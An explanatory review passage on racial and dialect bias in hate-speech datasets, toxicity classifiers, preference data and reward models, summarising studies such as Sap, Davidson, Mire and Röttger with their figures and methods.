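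The experiment shows that the label on an AAE tweet depends on what annotators know about the writer and the dialect, but not that the control group was prejudiced. Someone who has never met "-ass" as an intensifier could take "I saw his ass yesterday" for an insult without any ill will towards Black people. *Annotators with Attitudes* later measured racist beliefs and found only a weak and inconsistent connection with ratings of AAE. The lower ratings may not always be fairer, either. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues note that people may hold back a judgment to avoid seeming prejudiced. A worker who did this might also excuse an AAE tweet that was a real attack on someone.

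### How researchers collected the tweets

Even if every label were fair, AAE could still correlate with "offensive" because of how the tweets were chosen. A tweet had to contain a HateBase term to enter the Davidson dataset. Many AAE tweets probably qualified because they contained a swear word or the n-word variant. HateBase also lists words whose main meaning is harmless, such as "bird" and "yankees", so a baseball fan's tweet could also qualify. Ordinary AAE tweets about dinner or the weather were left out because they contained no listed term. The resulting sample has many harmless tweets in white-aligned English and almost none in AAE, so a classifier trained on it learns to treat AAE itself as a sign of offence.

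*Hate speech detection and racial bias mitigation in social media* (Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2020) cites Wiegand and colleagues, who attribute many false alarms on other datasets to this kind of sampling. Wiegand and colleagues also attribute high scores on some of the original datasets to models having learned the bias in them.

The problem extends to other datasets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five datasets: the Davidson and Founta datasets, one by Waseem and Hovy, one by Waseem with labels from feminist and anti-racist activists, and one that Golbeck and colleagues labelled themselves. They ran the classifiers on tweets by users who, according to Blodgett's model, wrote mostly in either Black-aligned or white-aligned English. The table shows the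 share of tweets that received each label.

| Training dataset | Predicted label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
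| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The only label that a classifier gave significantly less often to Black-aligned tweets was "racism" in the Waseem and Hovy dataset, and it almost never gave that label to tweets from either group. The classifier trained on the activists' labels called Black-aligned tweets sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones, so annotators' expertise in racism and sexism evidently doesn't prevent the bias.

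Davidson and colleagues then compared only tweets that contained the same word, either the n-word variant or "bitch". They conclude that the disparities mostly persist, though they are usually smaller. But the classifiers trained on the Davidson and Founta datasets gave one of two toxic labels to nearly every tweet containing either word, whichever group the writer belonged to. The severity of the label differed between groups, though not always in the same direction. The Founta classifier labeled Black-aligned tweets with "bitch" as hateful 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones, while the Davidson classifier labeled tweets with the n-word variant as hate speech slightly less often when they were Black-aligned.

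These two words can't explain most of the overall gap. The n-word variant appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%. Even if the Davidson classifier flagged all of these tweets and no tweet contained both words, they would account for only 3.3 percentage points of the 13.8-point gap.

Davidson and colleagues also point out that 48% of the Founta dataset's crowd workers were in Venezuela. Many may have labelled AAE tweets without ever encountering the dialect before.

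### Swear words and grammar

Harris, Halevy and colleagues tested how much swear words in general contribute to classifier bias in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (2022). They trained BERT on the Davidson and Founta datasets and ran it on about 6,000 AAE tweets containing swear words. They then replaced the swear words with milder ones of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass", and ran it again.

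| Label | Original tweets | Swear words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (Davidson) | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Hate speech (Davidson) | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Abusive (Founta) | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hateful (Founta) | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Swear words matter, but the classifiers still flagged more than half of the edited tweets. Some of those flags may be due to imperfect editing. When Harris and colleagues checked 50 tweets by hand, the replacement had removed all the swear words and kept the meaning in 78% of them. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the experiment and confirmed the direction of the effect but found that its size depended heavily on the list of replacement words.

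Grammar seemed to have little effect on the labels. The Davidson classifier called 28.5% of all the AAE tweets offensive, and between 25% and 29% of those with particular AAE features, such as "finna" (about to) or "be" for habitual actions. This is a weak test because the comparison tweets were also in AAE and probably had other features of the dialect. The study also had no matching set of white-aligned tweets, so it can't show whether a swear word makes an "offensive" label more likely in AAE tweets than in others.

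If swear words do explain much of the gap, whether the labels are wrong depends on how "offensive" is defined. The Davidson dataset defines offensive language as language with offensive terms that are "not necessarily inappropriate". By that definition, a friendly tweet with a swear word is correctly labelled offensive. The harm comes later, if a platform uses the classifier to delete "offensive" tweets and removes ordinary conversation by people who swear casually.

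### Whether the dialects differ in toxicity

The dialect estimates could exaggerate the disparity. Blodgett's model relies on word frequencies, and Davidson and colleagues point out that it may identify AAE by some of the same words that the classifiers use to identify abuse. Tweets it labels as AAE would then be classified as abusive more often partly because of this shared vocabulary.

Sap and colleagues checked this with 5.4 million tweets from survey participants who had stated their race. On average, the Davidson classifier gave Black participants' tweets a 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white participants' tweets. The averages by estimated dialect were 38.7% for AAE and 18.5% for white-aligned English. The disparity is therefore not just an artefact of the dialect model. The gap by race is smaller partly because many Black Americans don't use AAE on Twitter,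 or use it only sometimes.

Both comparisons lack independent labels for whether the tweets were toxic. Sap and colleagues treat the gaps as bias by assuming that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and they acknowledge that testing this would require a deep understanding of social norms about swearing. Davidson and colleagues would expect racist hate speech to be more common in white-aligned tweets, since Black people are so often its targets. The assumption of equal toxicity is less secure for the "offensive" label, because it depends on whether casual swearing counts.

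The experiment with dialect notes doesn't depend on this assumption. The groups of workers rated the same tweets, so their ratings could not have differed because one dialect is more toxic than another. The experiment is the study's best evidence that the labels are part of the problem, though it can't show how much of the problem comes from the labels and how much from the sampling.

### Stereotypes about the people a post mentions

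Classifiers can also mislabel a post because of who it is about. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) looked for social stereotypes in individual annotators, a finished dataset and classifiers trained on it.

In the first stage, 857 American adults rated the typical member of each of eight groups, including immigrants, Muslims and women, for warmth and competence. They then labelled 56 posts about those groups as hate speech or not. Each extra point on the eight-point competence scale was associated with 3% more hate speech labels for posts about that group. People were apparently a little more alert to attacks on groups they respected. Perceived warmth made no significant difference. The researchers had deliberately chosen posts that earlier annotators disagreed about, so the effect is probably smaller on clear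 cases.

The dataset contained 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labelled by 18 trained annotators. The researchers measured stereotypes by how closely a group's name was associated with words for warmth or competence in English Wikipedia, rather than asking people for their opinions. As in the first stage, annotators disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups with low competence scores. But they labelled more of those posts as hate speech, whereas the untrained participants had labelled fewer. The trained annotators were mostly young, educated liberals who had studied hate speech against marginalised groups, which may explain the difference. Gab users may also have attacked those groups more often.

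In the third stage, classifiers trained on these labels raised more false alarms about groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. The BERT classifiers wrongly flagged every non-hateful post that mentioned "bisexual", but only 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist". Results for missed hate speech varied by classifier type.

The study finds stereotypes at every stage but doesn't show that they pass from one stage to the next. The untrained participants did not label the dataset, their effect ran in the opposite direction, and the Wikipedia scores don't measure any annotator's beliefs. A classifier could also learn to associate the word "bisexual" with hate because most posts containing it were hateful, even if annotators had labelled them all correctly.

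Newer systems also treat groups differently. Fasching and Lelkes tested seven moderation systems on 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*. PsyPost's *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies new study reveals* reports that in several of the language models, the threshold for labeling a negative statement hate speech depended on the group.

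### Removing the bias from a trained model

Relabelling a large dataset is expensive, so researchers have tried to correct the model instead. Xia and colleagues used adversarial training. One part of their system turns a tweet into a list of numbers, and a second part uses those numbers to predict toxicity. A third part, the adversary, uses the same numbers to predict the dialect. Training pushes the first part to keep information that helps predict toxicity and to discard information that helps the adversary.

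On the Founta dataset, training the classifier to remove dialect information cut the share of AAE tweets wrongly marked abusive from 20.9% to 17.7% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On the Davidson dataset, the same error rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Xia and colleagues blame the lack of AAE tweets with a non-toxic label, which left little room for a measured improvement. The method is also limited because the same words indicate both AAE and toxicity in these datasets. When the researchers continued the training to remove more of the dialect information, accuracy at detecting toxicity collapsed.

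Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared several other methods on the Founta dataset. One trains a small model only on the estimated dialect, alongside the main model, so that the main model gains little from learning what dialect alone can predict. Another trains only on the third of the examples that are hardest for a model. The researchers also tried changing the labels. They used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to rewrite toxic-labelled AAE tweets in white-aligned English, and relabelled the original as non-toxic if a classifier rated the new version non-toxic. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels.

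The table gives the share of non-toxic AAE tweets that each model wrongly flagged, and the share it flagged of all tweets by users who had stated their race.

| Method | AAE tweets wrongly flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Small dialect model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest examples only | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
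| Changed labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Training on the hardest examples reduced false alarms on AAE but left the racial gap almost unchanged. Changing the labels worked best on both measures, but only narrowed the gap from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points. Some of the improvement may come from treating swearing more leniently, since GPT-3 tended to drop swear words when rewriting. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and on average agreed with 84% of them. The researchers present the method as a demonstration and warn against using it in practice, partly because GPT-3's training data probably contained little AAE.

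The model with changed labels scored slightly worse on the original test set, with an F1 score of 91.6 against 92.3 for the uncorrected model. Zhou and colleagues warn that neither score is fully reliable, because the test labels are biased too. A developer who chose the higher-scoring model would have picked the one with the larger racial gap. Results from different studies are also hard to compare. According to the review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, each study reports some effect from its own method, but few systematic comparisons exist.

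Better labels may not be enough either, because modern classifiers usually start from a language model already trained on other text. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* found that such models associated AAE speakers with very negative stereotypes. When prompted to match people to jobs, the models assigned AAE speakers less prestigious ones, although the prompts did not mention race.

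### Current moderation systems

Older classifiers are still in use, and at least one shows much the same disparity. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used model trained on labelled online comments, on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the AAE tweets and 0.15 for the others. Ghimire calculated false-alarm rates by assuming that every tweet was harmless, and did not adjust the comparison for swearing.

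For newer systems, casual swearing may be less of a problem than reclaimed slurs such as the n-word variant. HateCheck, a set of test sentences from 2021, includes both. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) recounts that the four systems in the original test handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but correctly passed only about 18–40% of the reclaimed slurs.

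*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested reclaimed slurs on language-model systems that platforms are adopting as Perspective API is phased out. Its 300 posts each contained the n-word, "bitch" or a homophobic slur. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and about 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed use. It tested four specialised moderation systems and four general language models, mostly from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

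Overall, the systems agreed poorly with the community's majority label, with Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every system had a negative kappa, meaning it agreed with Black annotators less often than chance would predict. WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its developers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots.

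Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt helped some systems and made others worse. With the definitions, only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better than the 59% accuracy of a program that calls every post reclaimed. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, improved substantially on the study's main measure, but partly because it became more lenient towards derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones.

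The annotators had an advantage over the systems, however, because they were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt only described the task. The workers in 2019 differed in a similar way, since some saw a note on the author's likely race and others saw only the tweet. Systems that receive such information can do better. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* gave GPT-4o simulated posts with details about their authors, and found that its decisions followed human norms about who may use a reclaimed slur. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* compared models' judgments with those of 1,854 people, and found close agreement for larger models but also pervasive demographic biases. To use this approach, a platform would have to know or guess the race of its users, and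 a wrong guess could get a harmless post removed.

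## Bias in preference data and in labels made by language models

The datasets discussed so far contain texts sorted into categories such as "toxic". Developers of chat models also collect preference data, for which annotators read two answers to the same message and choose the better one. These choices affect how the finished model writes to all its users.

### How a choice between two answers becomes a reward

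Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text from a vast collection of documents, a stage known as pretraining. They then adapt a language model into a reward model, which takes a message and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts these numbers until they predict the annotators' choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(annotator chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

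Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. Equal rewards predict an even split, and a larger gap predicts a more lopsided one. Finally, the developers train the chat model to produce high-reward answers without straying too far from what it would have written before. In theory, this multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly the reward counts, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

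Suppose a user asks in AAE, "My landlord ain't fixed the heat in three weeks, what I'm supposed to do?" One answer is also in AAE, "You ain't gotta put up with that. Send him a letter, keep a copy, then call the housing inspector." The other gives the same advice in Standard American English. Annotators who care only about the advice should split evenly, but others dislike the dialect and always choose the standard version. The table shows what happens if the chat model originally wrote both answers equally often.

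| Annotators who always reject the AAE answer | Choices for the standard answer | Reward gap | Standard answers after training, β = 1 | Standard answers after training, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 73% |
| 20% | 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 88% |
| 40% | 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 99% |

The chat model reproduces the annotators' split when β is 1, but when β is 5, a dislike shared by only a fifth of the annotators makes 88% of the answers standard.

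The data would look the same if those annotators had other reasons, such as expecting software to write formally or thinking that a chatbot using AAE is mocking AAE speakers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) cites a study in which AAE speakers themselves rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

Annotators can also choose only between the answers they see. If both are in standard English, the data don't show whether anyone would have liked an answer in AAE. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a dataset can have diverse participants and still give them only a narrow range of opinions to express.

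### How reward models score African American English

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models score the better answer higher. They used rules of grammar and pronunciation to convert the messages and answers into African American English (AAE), and assumed that the better answer was still better afterwards. All 17 models were less accurate on the AAE versions, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one comparison, the message asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model scored the refusal higher in standard English, but in AAE it preferred an answer that supplied a PIN.

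The researchers also compared scores for the same answer in both dialects. All 17 models scored the standard version higher, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 (0.5 conventionally counts as medium and 0.8 as large). The models did so even when the user's message was in AAE, as in the example about the landlord.

The conversion rules may have exaggerated this effect. AAE-speaking students had rated texts converted by some of these rules as only moderately natural, about 3 out of 5. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six reward models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no significant difference. The models may have penalised odd-looking text more than the dialect itself. But the human-written texts were mostly tweets and did not respond to a user's message, so they are a poor match for what reward models normally score.

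In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) tested ten reward models on reasoning problems written in both standard English and AAE, with the same correct answer following both versions of each problem. For eight models, the dialect of the problem made a significant difference to the score, but the direction depended on the subject. Problems about algorithms scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored slightly higher in AAE. All the differences were small. Since the wording of the answer never changed, the test can't show whether reward models penalise answers written in AAE.

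Neither study connects the scores to particular annotators. Mire and colleagues think accuracy may be lower partly because AAE is scarce in preference datasets, which could be true even if no annotator disliked the dialect.

### Who the raters are

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records who gave each rating. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, talked to 21 language models from 2023 and rated the answers. The ranking of the models depended on who was rating. For example, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these shifts are probably due to chance, because rankings based on random samples of 100 people also varied widely. Participants also chose their own topics, so they weren't all judging the same answers.

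Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting 100 Americans choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white, their choices tended to suit the US population as a whole slightly better than a representative group's choices did. But they suited people who weren't white less well, which a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would miss.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested whether differences between groups' ratings affect the trained model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a pool of 1,761 answers to prompts about gender, then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Training on women's ratings reduced toxicity by 3.4 percentage points more than training on men's. Emotional awareness improved by 5.0 points more with liberals' ratings than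 with conservatives', and by 4.7 points more with white participants' ratings than with Black participants'.

This is better evidence than PRISM that raters affect a model's behaviour, but Ali and colleagues did not measure prejudice either. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware, so their ratings may have given the models less to correct. People within each group also disagreed a lot (Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group), so a model trained on "women's preferences" reflects a mixture of conflicting views.

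### When raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. In a sample of these pairs, the most common cause was length, which played a part in 38% of the disagreements in the first dataset and 44% in the second. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%.

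Prejudice would be hard to detect in such data from overall agreement, because ordinary differences in taste already cause so much disagreement. Some disagreements did concern social groups. In one pair, both answers objected to a user's question about why Latinos are privileged, and annotators disagreed about which objection was better.

The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained did not reflect this disagreement well. One was trained on labels that combined the annotators' ratings, and it predicted scores on a five-point scale. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one, and still by 1.34 points when some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Training on each annotator's label separately did not solve the problem. Reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer,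 instead of a single score, were better at recognising disputed pairs.

Majority voting can magnify a prejudice here too. In the landlord example, suppose a fifth of annotators always reject AAE and β is 5. Taking a majority vote of five annotators on each comparison before training then raises the share of standard answers from 88% to 98%.

In the experiments by Ali and colleagues, keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Keeping them also provided about three times as many training examples, which may explain part of the improvement.

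### Biases from raters and from pretraining

A reward model starts out as a language model, so some of its biases may come from pretraining text. Researchers can test this by training reward models on the same human choices but starting from different language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did so with Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They then had the reward models score single words as answers to questions such as what is "the greatest thing ever".

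The Llama-based reward models scored words about achievement and independence higher than the Gemma-based ones did, while the Gemma-based models scored words about love and relationships higher. The gap narrowed during training but remained after 77,000 comparisons. It had largely disappeared after about 100,000, although reward models based on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from the others at that point. The raters can't have caused these differences, because their choices were the same for every model. The experiment shows that reward models can inherit values from pretraining, but it didn't test attitudes towards race or dialect.

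AAE is at a disadvantage before annotators make any choices. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major pretraining datasets, and filters remove a disproportionate amount of it. Elle tested nine language models that had not yet been trained on human feedback. All nine predicted the AAE version of a problem less well than the standard version, which shows unfamiliarity with AAE rather than hostility to it. On average, they gave each word or word fragment in the standard version about 1.75 times as much probability as in the AAE version.

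Pretraining text also contains stereotypes, and human feedback may only hide them. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* tested models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. According to *Dialect vs Demographics*, both described African Americans positively when the prompt named their race, but produced negative stereotypes when dialect was the only clue. Annotators can easily reject an openly racist answer, but they are less likely to notice bias against a dialect, because seeing it requires comparing the model's answers to the same text in two dialects.

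Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* that preference data can introduce bias too. They trained reward models on comments from a Reddit legal advice forum, treating comments with more upvotes as the better answers. They put "I am black." in front of one copy of an answer and "I am white." in front of another. A reward model based on Llama 2 scored the copy with "I am black." higher 79% of the time. It also scored "I am a woman." above "I am a man." 90% of the time.

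The researchers attribute the bias to the data because reward models based on seven different language models were all sensitive to such phrases. This isn't conclusive, since the language models may have learned similar associations from similar web text. The bias is also the opposite of what prejudice against Black people or women would produce. The upvotes came from forum users, not from annotators following instructions.

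Reward models can also share a bias. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with answers to US opinion surveys. The models differed in how closely they matched public opinion overall, but the groups they matched best were mostly the same, including people in the South and people with less formal education. The cause could be similar pretraining text or similar preference data.

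### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly use language models to label data, including to choose the better of two answers for preference data. A single model with fixed settings will usually give the same text the same label every time, and it isn't affected by fatigue. But this consistency removes only random error. If a model classifies hostile posts without slurs as harmless, it will repeat that error throughout the dataset.

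Labeling with a language model also removes disagreement between annotators as a warning sign. Annotator-level labels can show that people disagreed about a post, but five runs of the same model would probably all return the same label. Adding different models helps only if they don't make the same errors.

A consistent model can still treat dialects differently. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared the sentiment labels that language models gave to texts in both AAE and standard English. When only the dialect changed, the label changed in 15% to 53% of cases, depending on the test.

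*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C., 2026) measured how strongly models associated stereotypical traits with tweets in two dialects. The bias was stronger when a model compared the two versions of a tweet than when it judged them one at a time. Extra training reduced some of the bias for single tweets, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over to comparisons. A developer who checks a model on one answer at a time could therefore underestimate its bias when it chooses between two answers for preference data.

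### Human and model labels for hate speech

*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) compares people and language models using about 136,000 labels from 8,472 crowd workers. The dataset records the group each post targets and each worker's age, gender, race, religion, politics and other attributes. The researchers could therefore test, for example, whether men label posts about gay people differently from other annotators who saw the same posts.

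They measured the direction of a difference separately from how often it occurred:

bias intensity = (labels more severe than the other group's − labels less severe) / all differing labels

If two groups differ on 40 out of 100 posts and each gives the more severe label on 20 of those, the intensity is 0. If one group gives the more severe label on 36 of the 40, the intensity is 0.8. The groups agree on 60 posts in both cases, but one group consistently sees more hate only in the second case.

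Giorgi and colleagues found many pairs of groups with low agreement but little or no directional bias, because the groups' disagreements mostly cancelled out. A low kappa is therefore not evidence that one group is systematically harsher or more lenient. An intensity of 0 also does not mean that every annotator is unbiased, because opposite biases within a group can cancel out.

In 16 of the 29 groups tested, members labelled posts attacking their own group significantly differently from other annotators. Ten of these groups flagged more hate and six flagged less, though most of the differences were mild. More generally, younger annotators tended to flag less hate than older ones.

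The researchers then had Solar, a small language model from 2023, relabel the posts. For each human label, the prompt listed the attributes of the person who gave it. People's labels differed significantly in 900 of the 1,950 combinations of annotator group and target group (46%), while Solar's differed in 65 (3.3%). The human figure may be too high, because each worker contributed about 17 labels and the test treats each label as if it came from a different person.

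Solar's labels could be biased despite its low figure, because the test measured only whether the label changed when the prompt described a different annotator. A model that called every attack on migrants harmless, whatever the description, would show no differences. Solar also failed to imitate the people it was supposed to represent. In the 36 combinations where both people and Solar showed a significant bias, the correlation between their intensities was −0.1, so the direction of the human bias did not help predict Solar's.

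*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested models that rated texts after being told to answer as a member of a particular group. Describing a group shifted all of a model's ratings up or down, in a direction not reliably connected to that group's views. Upward shifts usually brought politeness ratings closer to people's ratings, because the models had started too low, but they moved offensiveness ratings further away. A dataset built from such simulated annotators would appear to contain diverse opinions, but the differences would mostly come from the model.

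### People who review a machine's suggestions

Many projects have a model suggest labels and people correct them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewers catch errors in such suggestions, in an experiment with 2,784 people in the United States. Participants looked at ten tables from company reports and checked greenhouse gas emissions figures supposedly suggested by an AI. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

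Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because accepting took less work. The effect was small, and overall accuracy did not fall, since these participants also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Neither a bonus for the most accurate participants nor a run of three wrong suggestions at the start made a meaningful difference.

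Attitudes mattered more than the experimental conditions. About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with favourable views overlooked more errors and were less accurate than the sceptics, after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Beck and colleagues did not assign these attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may have made them better reviewers.

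Participants caught 82% of wrong digits in the emissions figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the rules for what counted as a valid figure to spot. Deciding whether a post fits a definition of hate speech is closer to that last kind of check. The comparison is only suggestive, because emissions figures have a correct answer and checking them doesn't involve prejudice. But a reviewer who sees nothing wrong with a hostile post has no reason to correct a model that labels it harmless.

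Reviewers who see the same suggestion may also agree with each other because they all accepted it. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can therefore overstate the quality of labels produced this way. They also cite a 2010 study in which errors in machine-suggested labels were more systematic than errors people made on their own, which makes them harder to remove by majority vote.

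## Whether a disputed label can be true

We can assume for a calculation that hostile posts without slurs are toxic and count every other label as a mistake, but researchers on a real project have to defend that assumption. If an annotator insists that the post about number 12 is harmless, the researchers can call her label wrong only if they can say what a correct label describes.

### What a label could be about

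A label such as "offensive" could mean that a post counts as offensive under a stated rule, that a defined population takes offense at it, or that the people it targets judge it offensive. It could also express only the annotator's own view.

On the first three accounts, one post can have three different correct labels. Suppose the families moving in at number 12 are Roma, a minority that many Europeans stereotype as thieves. The forum prohibits slurs, threats and claims that a named ethnic group is criminal. The post names no group, so its correct label under that rule is "allowed". A survey of all the forum's users would find that 38% consider the post offensive, so the correct label for their reaction is "offensive to 38%". Among Roma users, 90% take the line about bikes as an attack on them, so the correct label by their judgment is "attack".

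These labels are answers to different questions, so they don't contradict each other. They seem to conflict only when a dataset records them all in one column headed "toxic". A program trained to apply the rule would then lose points on a test set labelled by Roma users, even though it did exactly what its developers intended.

If a label expresses only the annotator's view, the post itself has no correct label. One annotator's "toxic" and another's "not toxic" can both be true, because each describes what that annotator thinks of the post.

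Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every ground truth through choices about categories, sources and labellers, so one task can have several. They describe a project in which researchers sorted images of the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types and trained a model that was 74% accurate. When the researchers regrouped the same pixels into 5 broader classes, a new model reached 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what the model is for, such as choosing a landing site.

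But a constructed label can still be plainly wrong. Another of their examples is a well-known mushroom dataset that puts species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class. That was a cautious choice, but a toxicologist could still show that one of those species is safe to eat. No laboratory test could settle the label on the post about number 12, so a project needs another way to check labels like that one.

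### Inviting opinions or applying a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen et al., 2021) distinguishes two ways to run an annotation project. In descriptive annotation, annotators report their own beliefs, as they would in a survey, while in prescriptive annotation they apply one belief set out in the project's guidelines, whether or not they share it. A researcher who studies how ideas of hate speech differ needs descriptive labels, while a company that wants software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

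To illustrate the contrast, they randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 tweets from the Davidson dataset as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

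The detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, mainly by getting annotators to flag the same tweets. They apparently didn't much change how often annotators flagged tweets. The published figures imply that annotators used the rarer label, presumably "hateful", about 20% of the time in the first two groups and 17% in the third.

Annotators given a short definition disagreed about mostly the same tweets as annotators asked for their personal feelings. This fits what Ross and colleagues found when they showed people Twitter's rule. Researchers who supply a two-line definition may believe they are enforcing a standard when they are collecting opinions. Röttger and colleagues think most NLP datasets have this problem, and that their labels reflect neither a clear range of beliefs nor one consistent rule.

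The two approaches differ on when prejudice counts as an error. In prescriptive annotation, a label is wrong if it departs from the rule, whatever the annotator's motive. A label that follows the rule is not an error, even if the annotator despises Roma people or the rule itself is prejudiced.

In descriptive annotation, the same annotator's "not offensive" is an accurate report of what she thinks, unless she misclicked or lied. The dataset can still be inaccurate as a survey of the forum's users if prejudiced people are overrepresented among the annotators. Suppose 20% of the users are prejudiced against Roma people, and 10% of these users find the post offensive, compared with 45% of the rest. Then 38% of all users find it offensive. If 60% of the annotators are prejudiced, the figure in the dataset will be about 24%, even though every annotator answered sincerely.

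| What the label is about | Correct label for the post | When a prejudiced annotator's label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The forum's rule | Allowed | When it departs from the rule |
| All users' reaction | Offensive to 38% | Never, if sincere, but too many such annotators distort the estimate |
| Roma users' judgment | Attack | When it departs from theirs |
| The annotator's own view | None | Never, if sincere |

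Surveys also need many respondents. With five annotators drawn at random from the users, the standard error of the 38% would be about 22 percentage points, and even with 100 it would be about 5. Röttger and colleagues accept that a representative spread of beliefs takes dozens or hundreds of annotators per text, which few datasets have.

### The case against a single truth

Descriptive annotation makes the most sense if there is no single right answer. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue that this is normal whenever people interpret language. They asked annotators which medical relation a sentence expresses. For one sentence linking gadolinium agents to signs of a disease in patients with kidney failure, annotators split between "cause" and "side effect". The official definitions distinguish the two, but most experts couldn't tell from the sentence which one applied. Aroyo and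 Welty propose keeping the whole spread of answers, which they call crowd truth. In their experiments, the spread stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence.

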